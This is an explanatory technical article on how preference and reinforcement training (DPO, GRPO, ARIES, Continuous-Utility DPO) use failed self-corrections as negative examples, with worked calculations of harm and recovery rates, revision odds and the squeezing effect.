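# What models learn when failed attempts at correction become negative examples

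## What is a failed correction, and how does it become a negative example?

Large language models write text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities learned in training. After a model answers a question, a user or developer can ask it to check and improve its answer, which researchers call self-correction. The second answer is sometimes better, but fairly often it is worse. Several training methods now use the worse answer as a negative example, which means they train the model to produce answers like it less often. What the model learns from this is an open question. It might become reluctant to attempt difficult corrections, or get better at telling which corrections to attempt, or the negative examples might have little effect.

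He, Lin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*. They showed MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, a picture of a horse and asked which term matched it, endotherms or ectotherms. The model correctly chose endotherms, explaining that a horse is a mammal and mammals regulate their body temperature internally. They then gave it a stock instruction to review its answer and check whether it had missed anything in the image. The model changed its answer to ectotherms, explaining that horses are cold-blooded. They put both answers into a training set, marking the first as preferred and the second as disfavored.

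The horse was no freak accident. On one benchmark of picture questions, the same instruction took this model's accuracy from 61.7% down to 48.5%.

### Drafts, revisions and what can happen between them

The model's first answer is the draft, and its second, which it writes with the draft in view, is the revision. If each answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible transitions: correct to correct, correct to wrong, wrong to correct, and wrong to wrong. A change from correct to wrong is a harmful flip, and a change from wrong to correct is a recovery.

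Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 models, gives counts for all four. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-70B on 3,270 yes-or-no reading comprehension questions:

| | Revision correct | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft correct | 2,762 | 159 (harmful flips) |
| Draft wrong | 122 (recoveries) | 227 |

Two rates summarise the table. The harm rate is the share of correct drafts that revision spoils, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that it repairs:

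$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{correct}\to\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}\to\text{correct} \;+\; \text{correct}\to\text{wrong}} = \frac{159}{2762+159} = 5.4\%$$

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}\to\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}\to\text{correct} \;+\; \text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}} = \frac{122}{122+227} = 35.0\%$$

A model that repairs a third of its errors and spoils one correct answer in eighteen sounds like a model that ought to revise. In fact revision cost it 37 correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points. The reason is that correct drafts were so much more common than wrong ones. Writing $a$ for the share of drafts that are correct, Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as

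$$\Delta = (1-a)\times\text{recovery rate} \;-\; a\times\text{harm rate}.$$

Here $a$ was 89.3%. If the two rates stayed the same, revision would have no net effect at a draft accuracy of about 87% and would improve accuracy below that. So whether a model should revise depends partly on how good its drafts are, and a change in its willingness to revise can raise accuracy on one set of questions and lower it on another.

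The original papers use other names for these quantities. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls recovery "correction" and harm "corruption". The denominators also vary, which is more likely to mislead readers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports harmful flips as a share of all problems. Before self-correction training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed correct answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of a set of mathematics problems. Only 52.6% of its drafts were correct, so its harm rate as defined above was about 30%.

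A "failed revision" can mean one that scores lower than its draft or one that leaves a wrong draft wrong. The second kind doesn't make the answer worse, but it uses up a correction attempt. Some training methods penalise both kinds, and others penalise only the first.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

He and colleagues stored the horse answers as a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To learn from such pairs they used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a simplification. Earlier methods fitted a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then trained the language model to please it. DPO does without the separate model and trains directly on the pairs, by minimising a quantity known as the loss. For a single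 pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected response (l for loser). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would answer $x$ with exactly the response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio of the first to the second, $\rho(y)$, measures how much training has changed the response's probability so far. It is above 1 if the response has become more likely and below 1 if it has become less likely, so its logarithm is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

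The loss then subtracts the rejected response's number from the chosen response's number. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference, and in the derivation it represents how strongly training should keep the model close to its starting point. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the chosen response is better. The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss small when that probability is high.

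Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the correct horse answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss drops to 0.626. It would drop to the same value if the probability of the correct answer didn't change and that of the wrong one fell to a quarter of its original value, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.

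Training lowers the loss by making many small changes to the model's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its behaviour. For one pair, the direction of the change is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is short for $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response in question. Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the parameter change that most steeply raises the probability of a response. The chosen response gets this change with a plus sign. The rejected one gets it with a minus sign, and that part of the update is the negative gradient. The factor in front starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the gap opens in the right direction, so a pair that the model already orders correctly has little further influence.

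In the horse case, the $x$ in He and colleagues' loss consists of the question and the picture, without the draft or the instruction to review it. The loss therefore treats "ectotherms" as if the model had given that answer on its first attempt.

### GRPO and the below-average attempt

Reinforcement learning takes another route. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts likelier. If the scorer is an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of tests for a computer program, the usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives an advantage:

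$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update multiplies each attempt's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by its advantage. An attempt above the group's average becomes likelier and one below it becomes less likely. (The full algorithm also limits how much any one update can reinforce or suppress an attempt, and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

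Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are correct, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1.73, three times the penalty for what may be the same mistake. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) uses a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The penalties in the first two cases are then −0.25 and −0.75, which is still a threefold difference.

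GRPO extends easily to revisions. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write the code behind a chart, and has the model produce one output and then a second with the first in view. But the basic formula compares an attempt with the rest of its group, not with the draft it revises. Suppose a scorer gives partial credit, and a revision scores 0.7 where its draft scored 0.8. If the group's average is 0.5, plain GRPO reinforces the revision, even though it made the answer worse. To penalise the worsening itself, a developer has to include the draft's score in the reward.

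### Four fates of a failed revision

The simplest way to handle a failed revision is to discard it. Kumar and colleagues tested one such method, STaR, which keeps only the cases where a revision repaired a wrong draft and trains the model to imitate them. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, likewise kept only the synthesized training examples whose final answer was correct. Neither method directly trains the model to make failed revisions less likely, so discarding is the natural baseline for judging every other treatment.

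A failed correction can also become the rejected half of a preference pair, as the horse answer did. He and colleagues built pairs from harmful flips and from recoveries, where the wrong draft is the rejected response. They made no pairs when both answers were correct or both were wrong, since neither could be preferred as the correct one. Their training set therefore excludes revisions that leave a wrong draft wrong. After this filtering, 26,981 questions yielded only 1,853 pairs for MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5.

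Reinforcement learning can penalise the failure instead. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a harmful flip and a wrong answer left wrong both score 0, and both fall below the average of any group that contains a success. To distinguish them, Kumar and colleagues added a bonus to the revision's reward, equal to a constant $\alpha$ times the change in score from draft to revision. The bonus is $-\alpha$ for a harmful flip, $+\alpha$ for a recovery, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

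Finally, the failure can be given back to the model to correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, collect wrong answers in an "error pool". Every five training iterations, the model gets some of these back with the question and a note that the solution was wrong, and has to analyse the mistake and write a corrected solution. *MusaCoder* (2026), on writing code for graphics processors, does something similar when every attempt in a group has failed, a case where GRPO alone provides no training signal. It puts the failed code and its error messages into a new prompt. Both methods reuse failed first attempts, but a developer could reuse failed revisions in the same way. A method can also combine these uses of failure. In *ScRPO*, a model that fails to correct an old mistake gets a below-average score for that attempt, and training makes the analysis that led to it less likely.

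### Three possible effects and how to tell them apart

A model trained with failed revisions as negative examples may become reluctant to revise in general, making fewer or less bold revisions even where revision would have helped. It may instead become selectively cautious, holding back on revisions likely to do harm but revising as much as before where revision is likely to help. Or the failed revisions may have little effect, and the model may behave much as it would have if the developer had discarded them.

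Three measurements together can separate these. The first is how often the model revises, which Kumar and colleagues track by how often the second answer differs from the first. The second is how much the model changes, since it may revise often but make only small edits. Kumar and colleagues measure this as the edit distance between draft and revision (roughly, the number of small edits needed to turn one into the other) divided by their combined length. The amount of change matters because the main worry is about ambitious revisions, which change much of the draft and are less likely to succeed but bring a larger gain when they do. In the extreme case, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, the model habitually repeats the draft with few or no changes.

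The remaining measurement is how many wrong drafts the model corrects at each level of difficulty. Li and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by sampling several answers, for instance twelve, and calculating the share that are correct.

| | How often it revises | How much it changes | Wrong drafts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reluctance | Less, whether the draft is right or wrong | Less | Fewer, including on problems within its reach |
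| Selective caution | Less on correct drafts | As much as before where the draft is fixable | As many as before at each level |
| Little effect | Same as with failures discarded | Same | Same |

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements, because a model that is reluctant to make changes can score better than one that makes them freely. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) illustrates this with speech transcripts. Giving the model the audio as well as the text made it change fewer words in its own transcripts. On three collections of speech, the damage it did fell by between 0.88 and 2.83 percentage points, while the repairs it made fell by between 0.15 and 0.74. The transcripts improved overall even though the model fixed fewer errors, as would happen if it had become more reluctant to change anything. When the transcripts came from a different system,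 damage fell and repairs rose, which reluctance alone would not predict. Both results came from the extra information, though a difference in prompts may also have contributed to the rise in repairs. The study involved no training, so it shows only what these patterns look like.

Recovery rates need to be compared separately for easy and hard problems because training usually improves the drafts too. For example, a model might have 100 wrong drafts, 60 on easy problems, of which it recovers half, and 40 on hard ones, of which it recovers a tenth. Its recovery rate is 34%. After training, it gets 40 of the easy problems right the first time, leaving 20 wrong drafts on easy problems and 40 on hard ones. If it corrects exactly as well as before at each level, its overall recovery rate falls to 23%. Someone looking only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the model was attempting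 fewer corrections.

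## What does a rejected revision teach about whether to revise?

Self-Correction Learning, He and colleagues' method, used only the question and the picture as the input for the horse pair. Adding the draft and the instruction to review it would have changed the pair's effect, because DPO compares two responses to the same input, and a question followed by a draft is a different input from the question alone.

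### Two ways to attach a pair

A developer can build at least three pairs from the same failure:

| Input | Chosen | Rejected | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Endotherms" | "Ectotherms" | A correct first answer |
| Question and draft | The draft, repeated | "Ectotherms" | Keeping the draft over this revision |
| Question and draft | "Endotherms", better explained | "Ectotherms" | One revision over another |

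A preference pair whose prompt contains only the question trains the model's first answers, making "ectotherms" less likely as a draft relative to "endotherms". This may well be useful, but the loss doesn't depend on what the model does after seeing a draft, and a wrong first attempt would have served just as well as the rejected answer. Such a pair can affect the model's willingness to revise only indirectly, because the same parameters produce drafts and revisions, so changing how the model drafts can also change how it revises.

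A preference pair can train revision directly if its prompt contains both the question and the draft. If the chosen response is the draft itself, training raises the odds that the model repeats the draft rather than making the rejected revision. If the chosen response is a better revision of the same draft, the model is trained on how to revise, since the loss depends only on the relative odds of the two revisions. Training may still change how often the model keeps its draft, through effects on individual tokens, but that change doesn't itself lower the loss.

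### How far DPO shifts the odds of revising

The case where the draft competes with the revision is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the model has two options, to repeat its draft or to make a certain kind of revision. Let $o$ be the odds of revising, meaning the probability of the revision divided by the probability of repeating the draft. The reference model has odds $o_{\text{ref}}$ and the model in training has odds $o_\theta$. The quantity inside the DPO loss then reduces to

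$$s = \beta \log\frac{o_\theta}{o_{\text{ref}}}$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$ for a pair that the revision wins and $-\log\sigma(-s)$ for a pair that the draft wins. If the revision wins in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s)$$

The slope of this expression is $\sigma(s) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(s) = p$. Solving for the odds gives

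$$o_\theta = o_{\text{ref}}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A revision that wins exactly half its pairs keeps its original odds. Its odds rise if it wins more often than that and fall if it wins less often. Because $1/\beta$ is an exponent, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the effect. Developers commonly set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10.

If the dataset contains only failed revisions, $p$ is 0 and the best odds are zero, so training pushes the model away from revising without limit. If the developer filters the failures out, $p$ is 1 and training pushes the model towards revising without limit. In practice the odds stop moving, because the updates shrink as the gap grows and developers stop training after a few passes over the data. But the stopping point depends on the length of training and the size of the updates, so the developer can't use it to estimate how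 often the revision works.

A model trained without failures can't learn a revision's success rate from its pairs. A revision that works 40% of the time and one that works 99% of the time both have a $p$ of 1 after filtering. Including the failures gives them different values of $p$. The developer can also change $p$ by choosing which pairs to keep, because $p$ is a share of the pairs in the dataset and need not match the model's real success rate. Someone who collects 1,000 failed revisions and 100 successful ones has a $p$ of 9%. Discarding 900 of the failures raises it to 50%, which removes any push for or against revising.

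### Frequent small wins against rare large ones

Discouraging a revision that usually fails can be a mistake if its occasional successes are large. Suppose a model can make either an ambitious revision or a small fix. The ambitious revision gains 10 points of quality 40% of the time and loses 2 points otherwise. The small fix gains 1 point 70% of the time and loses 1 point otherwise. Developers pair each revision with the draft.

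| | Beats the draft | Expected gain | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious revision | 40% | +2.8 points | 0.67 | about 0.017 |
| Small fix | 70% | +0.4 points | 2.33 | about 4,800 |

The ambitious revision is worth seven times as much on average, but training discourages it because a preference pair records which response won and not by how much. A ten-point success therefore counts the same as a one-point success.

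If the model starts out equally likely to keep its draft, make the small fix or attempt the ambitious revision, its average gain is 1.07 points per draft. After training to the optimum at a $\beta$ of 1, it attempts the ambitious revision 17% of the time and makes the small fix 58% of the time, and the average gain drops to 0.70. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, it makes the small fix almost every time and gains 0.40. The share of its revisions that beat the draft rises from 55% before training to 63% at a $\beta$ of 1 and 70% at a $\beta$ of 0.1, so a developer who tracked only that share would think the training had worked even though the average gain fell.

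DPO would still discourage the ambitious revision if it were compared directly with the small fix. It beats the small fix only when it succeeds, which is again 40% of the time. At these stakes, the ambitious revision is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above one in six, but DPO discourages it whenever that chance is below one in two.

The same flaw can make a model too bold. A revision that gains 1 point 70% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise loses 2.3 points on average, yet DPO would still multiply its odds by 2.33. DPO is biased towards revisions that win often, which makes a model too cautious when the rare outcomes are large successes and too bold when they are large failures. Ambitious revisions are usually thought of as having a low chance of success and a large gain, and for those the result is too much caution.

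### From one failed text to a kind of act

The calculation treats "ambitious revision" as a single option, but a real pair contains two particular texts. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected text relative to the chosen one. The model would almost never have produced that exact text again anyway, and any wider effect comes through the parameters that also produce other texts. From the horse failure, a model might learn that horses are not cold-blooded, that it should leave an answer alone when the explanation is coherent, or that repeating a draft is generally safe. Only the last would be a general reluctance to revise, and which of these a model learns is an empirical question.

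If the dataset contains only failures, there is some reason to expect the model to learn the broad lesson. The rejected revisions differ in subject, length and type of mistake, while the chosen response is always a copy of the draft. Copying is therefore the one behaviour that all the pairs reinforce, and it's easy for a language model to learn. If the dataset also contains revisions that beat their drafts, copying is the rejected response in those pairs, and the model has to find some feature that distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

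### Ties and hard corrections

Every revision considered so far has either beaten its draft or lost to it. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, most revisions tie with their drafts, and a tie forms no preference pair, as in He and colleagues' dataset. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) note the same limit for worked solutions to mathematics problems in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, where DPO cannot use binary labels to compare two solutions that are both correct or both wrong.

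In Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B, 2,989 of the 3,270 revisions tied with their drafts. The other 281 could form pairs between draft and revision, and the revision would win 122 of these (the recoveries) and lose 159 (the harmful flips), so $p$ is 43.4%. If the model treated all drafts alike, DPO would multiply its odds of revising by 0.77 at a $\beta$ of 1 and by 0.07 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Revising less would be the right change on average. Right-or-wrong scoring makes every win and every loss the same size, so missing magnitudes are not a problem here, and $p$ falls below one half exactly when revision destroys more correct answers than it creates.

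But the model can treat drafts differently, since the draft is part of its input. Under this scoring, revising a correct draft can only lose or tie, and revising a wrong draft can only win or tie. For a model that could tell the two apart perfectly, $p$ would be 0 on correct drafts and 1 on wrong ones, so it would learn selective caution, keeping correct drafts and revising wrong ones. For a model that couldn't tell them apart at all, $p$ would be the pooled 43.4% on every draft, so it would revise less across the board and give up some of its 122 recoveries. The same 281 pairs can produce either outcome, depending on how well the model judges its own drafts.

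Suppose a wrong draft contains a difficult error that the model repairs in one attempt out of twenty. The nineteen failed attempts tie with the draft because both are wrong, so they form no pairs and add no training signal. The successful attempt forms a pair that the revision wins. Among the pairs, $p$ is 1, so training encourages an attempt that fails 95% of the time. This is the opposite of the worry that failed corrections make models timid. When answers are scored only as right or wrong and ties are left out, pairs between draft and revision can discourage hard corrections only indirectly, if the model mistakes a wrong draft for a correct one and applies what it learned from revisions that made correct drafts wrong.

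All of this depends on excluding ties. A developer who wanted to avoid futile revisions might count each tie as a win for the draft. That would make $p$ 5%, and at a $\beta$ of 1, DPO would cut the odds of attempting the correction to about a twentieth of their starting value. Settling ties by a coin toss would make $p$ 52.5% and raise the odds by about a tenth. Papers rarely discuss such decisions at length, but for hard problems this one determines whether DPO raises or lowers the odds of attempting a correction.

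Training data can also pair a failed hard correction, as the rejected response, with a successful revision of the same draft. Both responses attempt the same difficult repair, so the pair favours the successful revision without favouring the unrevised draft.

### ARIES

ARIES attaches pairs to the draft and trains on both outcomes. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) developed it to teach a fairly small model to improve its own answers. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* describes the method, and another version of the paper, *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, calls it EVOLVE. In their tests, existing models showed no clear ability to refine their answers and sometimes made them worse.

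The objective for the revising model is to produce a revision $y'$ that people (or a judge standing in for them) would prefer to the draft $y$, without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\,P(y'\succ y\mid x)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y)\big)$$

$P(y'\succ y\mid x)$ is the probability that the revision wins a comparison with the draft, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the revisions the model might write. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

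To train for this, Zeng and colleagues take a preference pair, with a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$, and use each response in turn as the draft. Write $\rho(y'\mid x,y)$ for the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss, now with the draft $y$ in the input. The loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w\mid x,y_l)-\log\rho(y_l\mid x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w\mid x,y_w)-\log\rho(y_l\mid x,y_w)\big]\Big)^2$$

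In the left-hand term, which could be called the repair term, the draft is the worse response, and training favours replacing it with the better one over repeating it. The right-hand term is a restraint term. Here the draft is the better response and a worse revision of it becomes the negative example, so training favours repeating the draft over making that revision. Zeng and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss on the question alone, so ARIES trains on preference pairs both with and without a draft in the prompt.

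Each pair contributes one term that pushes the model to revise and one that pushes it to keep the draft, and the two balance. Suppose a model couldn't tell which response was better, and changed its log-odds of switching by the same amount $s$ whichever one was the draft. The loss would be $(\tfrac12-\beta s)^2+(\tfrac12+\beta s)^2$, which is lowest at $s=0$. The model can therefore lower the loss only by recognising the better response, not by becoming more or less willing to revise overall. This balance distinguishes ARIES from a dataset of collected failures, in which $p$ can be anything.

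The squared terms also limit how far training on any pair can shift the model. DPO's loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. The repair term reaches zero when the log-odds of the better response over the draft have risen by exactly $1/(2\beta)$. If they rise further, the term grows again, and training lowers them. The same cap applies to the restraint term. In the experiments, however, Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which puts the cap at 50. The odds could therefore grow by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$, before the loss started to reverse the change. A cap that loose is unlikely to have protected any kind of revision from suppression.

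Training proceeds in rounds, and the model's own answers and refinements supply data for further training. Zeng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions on which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for length, the trained model's first answers won 45.0% of the comparisons, and its answers after three rounds of self-refinement won 62.3%.

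A gain of 17.3 points rules out behaviour collapse, since a model that only repeated its drafts would have gained nothing. So a model can train on worse revisions as negative examples and still improve its drafts by revising them. But a win rate doesn't measure how large the edits were, how often the model kept a draft, or how many good drafts it spoiled. The comparison is between answers with and without refinement, so it also can't isolate the contribution of the restraint term. And most AlpacaEval instructions don't require the model to fix a difficult error.

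The cap doesn't seem to be responsible for the gain either. A version of ARIES with DPO's log-sigmoid loss in place of the squares, and so without a cap, reached 66.2%. (One sign in the published formula for that version appears to conflict with its derivation, which may be a misprint.)

#### Where the objective comes from

*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) introduced the objective. It sets two policies against each other. One revises drafts so that the revision is preferred to the draft as often as possible, while the other writes drafts that leave the reviser as little as possible to improve. Both stay close to the reference model, and in practice a single language model does both jobs. ARIES keeps the reviser's objective but trains drafting with ordinary DPO.

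Choi and colleagues also derive what the ideal reviser would do. It multiplies the reference probability of each revision by $e^{P(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta}$. They count a comparison of a draft with itself as a tie, with a probability of one half. Relative to keeping the draft, a revision that wins with probability $p$ therefore has its odds multiplied by

$$e^{(p-\frac12)/\beta}$$

This stays finite even when $p$ is 0 or 1, which is why the log-odds have a cap of $1/(2\beta)$. In the worked example, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the ambitious revision by 0.37 and those of the small fix by 7.4. These factors are much milder than DPO's 0.017 and 4,800, but the formula still depends only on how often each revision wins, so it still favors the small fix and discourages the more valuable ambitious revision.

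Their experiment comes close to directly comparing the two ways of attaching a pair. They trained three copies of LLaMA-7B on the same 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy with their method, which uses the pairs both with and without a draft in the input. They trained the other two with only the post in the input, one using DPO and the other using IPO, a related method with a squared loss. All three models then revised their own summaries, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries.

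On news articles, which none of the three models had seen in preference training, the model trained with drafts improved its win rate from about 86% to 90% over five revisions, while the DPO and IPO models gained nothing from revising. IPO also uses a squared loss, so the shape of the loss can't fully explain the difference. The draft in the input is a more likely explanation. However, the advantage over DPO was already 10.5 points for the first summaries, before any revision, and grew to 15.2 points after the fifth.

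This training is weaker evidence about failed revisions because Choi and colleagues' method takes two responses that a model wrote separately and presents one as a revision of the other. The rejected response in the restraint term was never an attempt to improve the draft it is paired with. The model learns not to replace a good answer with a worse one, but it isn't trained on the mistakes it would make in trying to improve that answer.

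### Can graded scores restore the missing sizes?

The obvious response to the worked example is to keep the scores, as Mohsin and colleagues do in Continuous-Utility DPO. They argue that a right-or-wrong label wastes information, because a solution with a single arithmetic slip gets the same label as one that is flawed from the start. In their system, a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores each solution from 0 to 1 based on its correctness, efficiency and coherence. The solution with the slip might get 0.5 and the one flawed from the start 0.2.

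Graded scores deal with ties. When a draft and its revision are both wrong, the revision can now score higher for better reasoning or lower for worse reasoning. Hard corrections that used to provide no signal return to the data, some as positive examples and some as negative ones. For example, if a wrong draft scores 0.30 and a wrong revision scores 0.25, the draft is preferred in a pair that wouldn't have existed under right-or-wrong scoring.

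Restoring the sizes is harder, because turning two scores into a chosen and a rejected response discards the gap all over again. Mohsin and colleagues' theory gets round this by assuming that the winner is partly a matter of chance. If two responses have a score gap of $\Delta U$, the higher-scoring one wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$. Putting this value of $p$ into the formula for the odds gives

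$$o_\theta = o_{\text{ref}}\times e^{\Delta U/\beta}$$

so a larger gap produces a larger push. Suppose the points in the worked example are hundredths of the 0-to-1 scale. The ambitious revision then wins 50.7% of its pairs and the small fix 50.1%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training multiplies their odds by 1.32 and 1.04, and for once the more valuable revision comes out ahead. This works because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line near zero, so small gaps average out to something close to the expected gain. With the raw points as scores it fails. A ten-point win and a hundred-point win would both be near-certain, the ambitious revision would win only 47% of its pairs, and training would discourage it as before.

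However, Mohsin and colleagues give ordinary DPO as their loss, and they always mark the higher-scoring solution as chosen. With these labels, the size of the score gap can affect training only through the selection of pairs. They deliberately mix pairs with wide and narrow gaps, and they report that the preferences the model learned followed the scores closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight line). But their proof covers randomly drawn labels and doesn't carry over to labels that always favour the higher score. A squared loss with the score gap as its target, instead of the fixed one half in ARIES, would recover the expected gain exactly.

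Mohsin and colleagues sampled solutions to 450 mathematics problems using eight prompts, each calling for a different strategy. They trained seven models first to choose the best strategy and then to carry it out well. They report that, across three benchmarks, ordinary DPO with binary labels improved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, while the new method improved it by 5.3 to 6.6. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on the DeepMath benchmark, accuracy was 64.2% before training, 65.3% after binary DPO and 69.8% after the new method.

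Much of this difference may come from things other than graded scores, such as the separate training on strategies. A narrower test gave the two methods equal fractions of the second-stage data and measured how often each won on held-out comparisons. For the DeepSeek model, binary DPO led 46.8% to 45.6% with a quarter of the data but trailed 56.4% to 58.9% with all of it. Graded scores therefore had a modest advantage in this test, and only with enough data.

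Revision plays a limited part in the method. Of 3,600 original solutions, 1,247 scored below 0.4, and the model that wrote them tried to repair each one for up to five rounds. Mohsin and colleagues kept a repaired version only if it scored higher than the original. They report that 87.8% of the attempts succeeded, while 5.4% stalled, 4.1% made the solution worse and 2.7% ran out of rounds. They discarded the unsuccessful attempts. About a quarter of the second-stage pairs include a repaired solution, and every pair is attached to the original problem.

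Continuous-Utility DPO therefore addresses the problem of missing sizes but barely tests what failed revisions teach. The model also never has to decide whether to revise, because the judge picks out the weak solutions and the repair prompt states that the solution contains errors or is incomplete.

The prompt also tells the model to preserve its original approach, which rules out the most ambitious revisions. On U-MATH, the hardest benchmark, four of the seven models did slightly worse after training. Mohsin and colleagues suspect that this restriction is partly responsible, because local repairs help little when a problem needs a different idea. The declines were only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and these models solved fewer than one problem in twenty to begin with, so the results only weakly support that explanation.

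## Where does the probability go when a failed attempt is pushed down?

When a model has only two options, penalizing one makes the other more likely. A model reviewing its own draft usually has more than two, such as keeping the draft, making a small fix or attempting an ambitious revision. If training makes the ambitious revision less likely, most of the lost probability tends to go to whichever option was already the most likely.

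### One penalty, three options

A model's probabilities come from scores, one for each option, through a function called the softmax:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its probability. In a language model the options are tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to whole choices, such as keeping a draft, if each choice has its own score.

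To penalise option $k$, training moves the scores in the direction that lowers $\log \pi_k$ most steeply. The slope of $\log \pi_k$ is $1-\pi_k$ with respect to the option's own score and $-\pi_j$ with respect to the score of an alternative $j$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$z_k \to z_k - \eta\,(1-\pi_k), \qquad z_j \to z_j + \eta\,\pi_j$$

The penalised option's score falls, and every alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The table shows two steps of size 1 that penalise the ambitious revision, for a model that initially keeps its draft half the time.

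| | Before | First change in score | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | 0.50 | +0.5 | 0.625 | 0.724 |
| Small fix | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.307 | 0.259 |
| Ambitious revision | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.068 | 0.017 |

In the first step, the ambitious revision loses 13.2 percentage points of probability, and 12.5 of them go to keeping the draft. If the two alternatives had split those points in proportion to their probabilities, keeping the draft would have gained only 8.2. It gains more because it is the likelier alternative and its score rises more than the other's, whereas equal rises would have left the odds between the two unchanged.

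In the second step the small fix loses probability too, although nothing penalised it. For a very small step, an alternative $j$ gains only if

$$\pi_j > \sum_i \pi_i^2 - \pi_k$$

The right-hand side is 0.18 at the start, so the small fix gains slightly. After the first step it is 0.42, and the small fix is now below that. Researchers call this the squeezing effect, and it gets worse as the penalised option becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole texts: penalising an already extremely unlikely text lowers the probability of nearly every other text and concentrates it on the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the same effect in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model was already very unlikely to produce.

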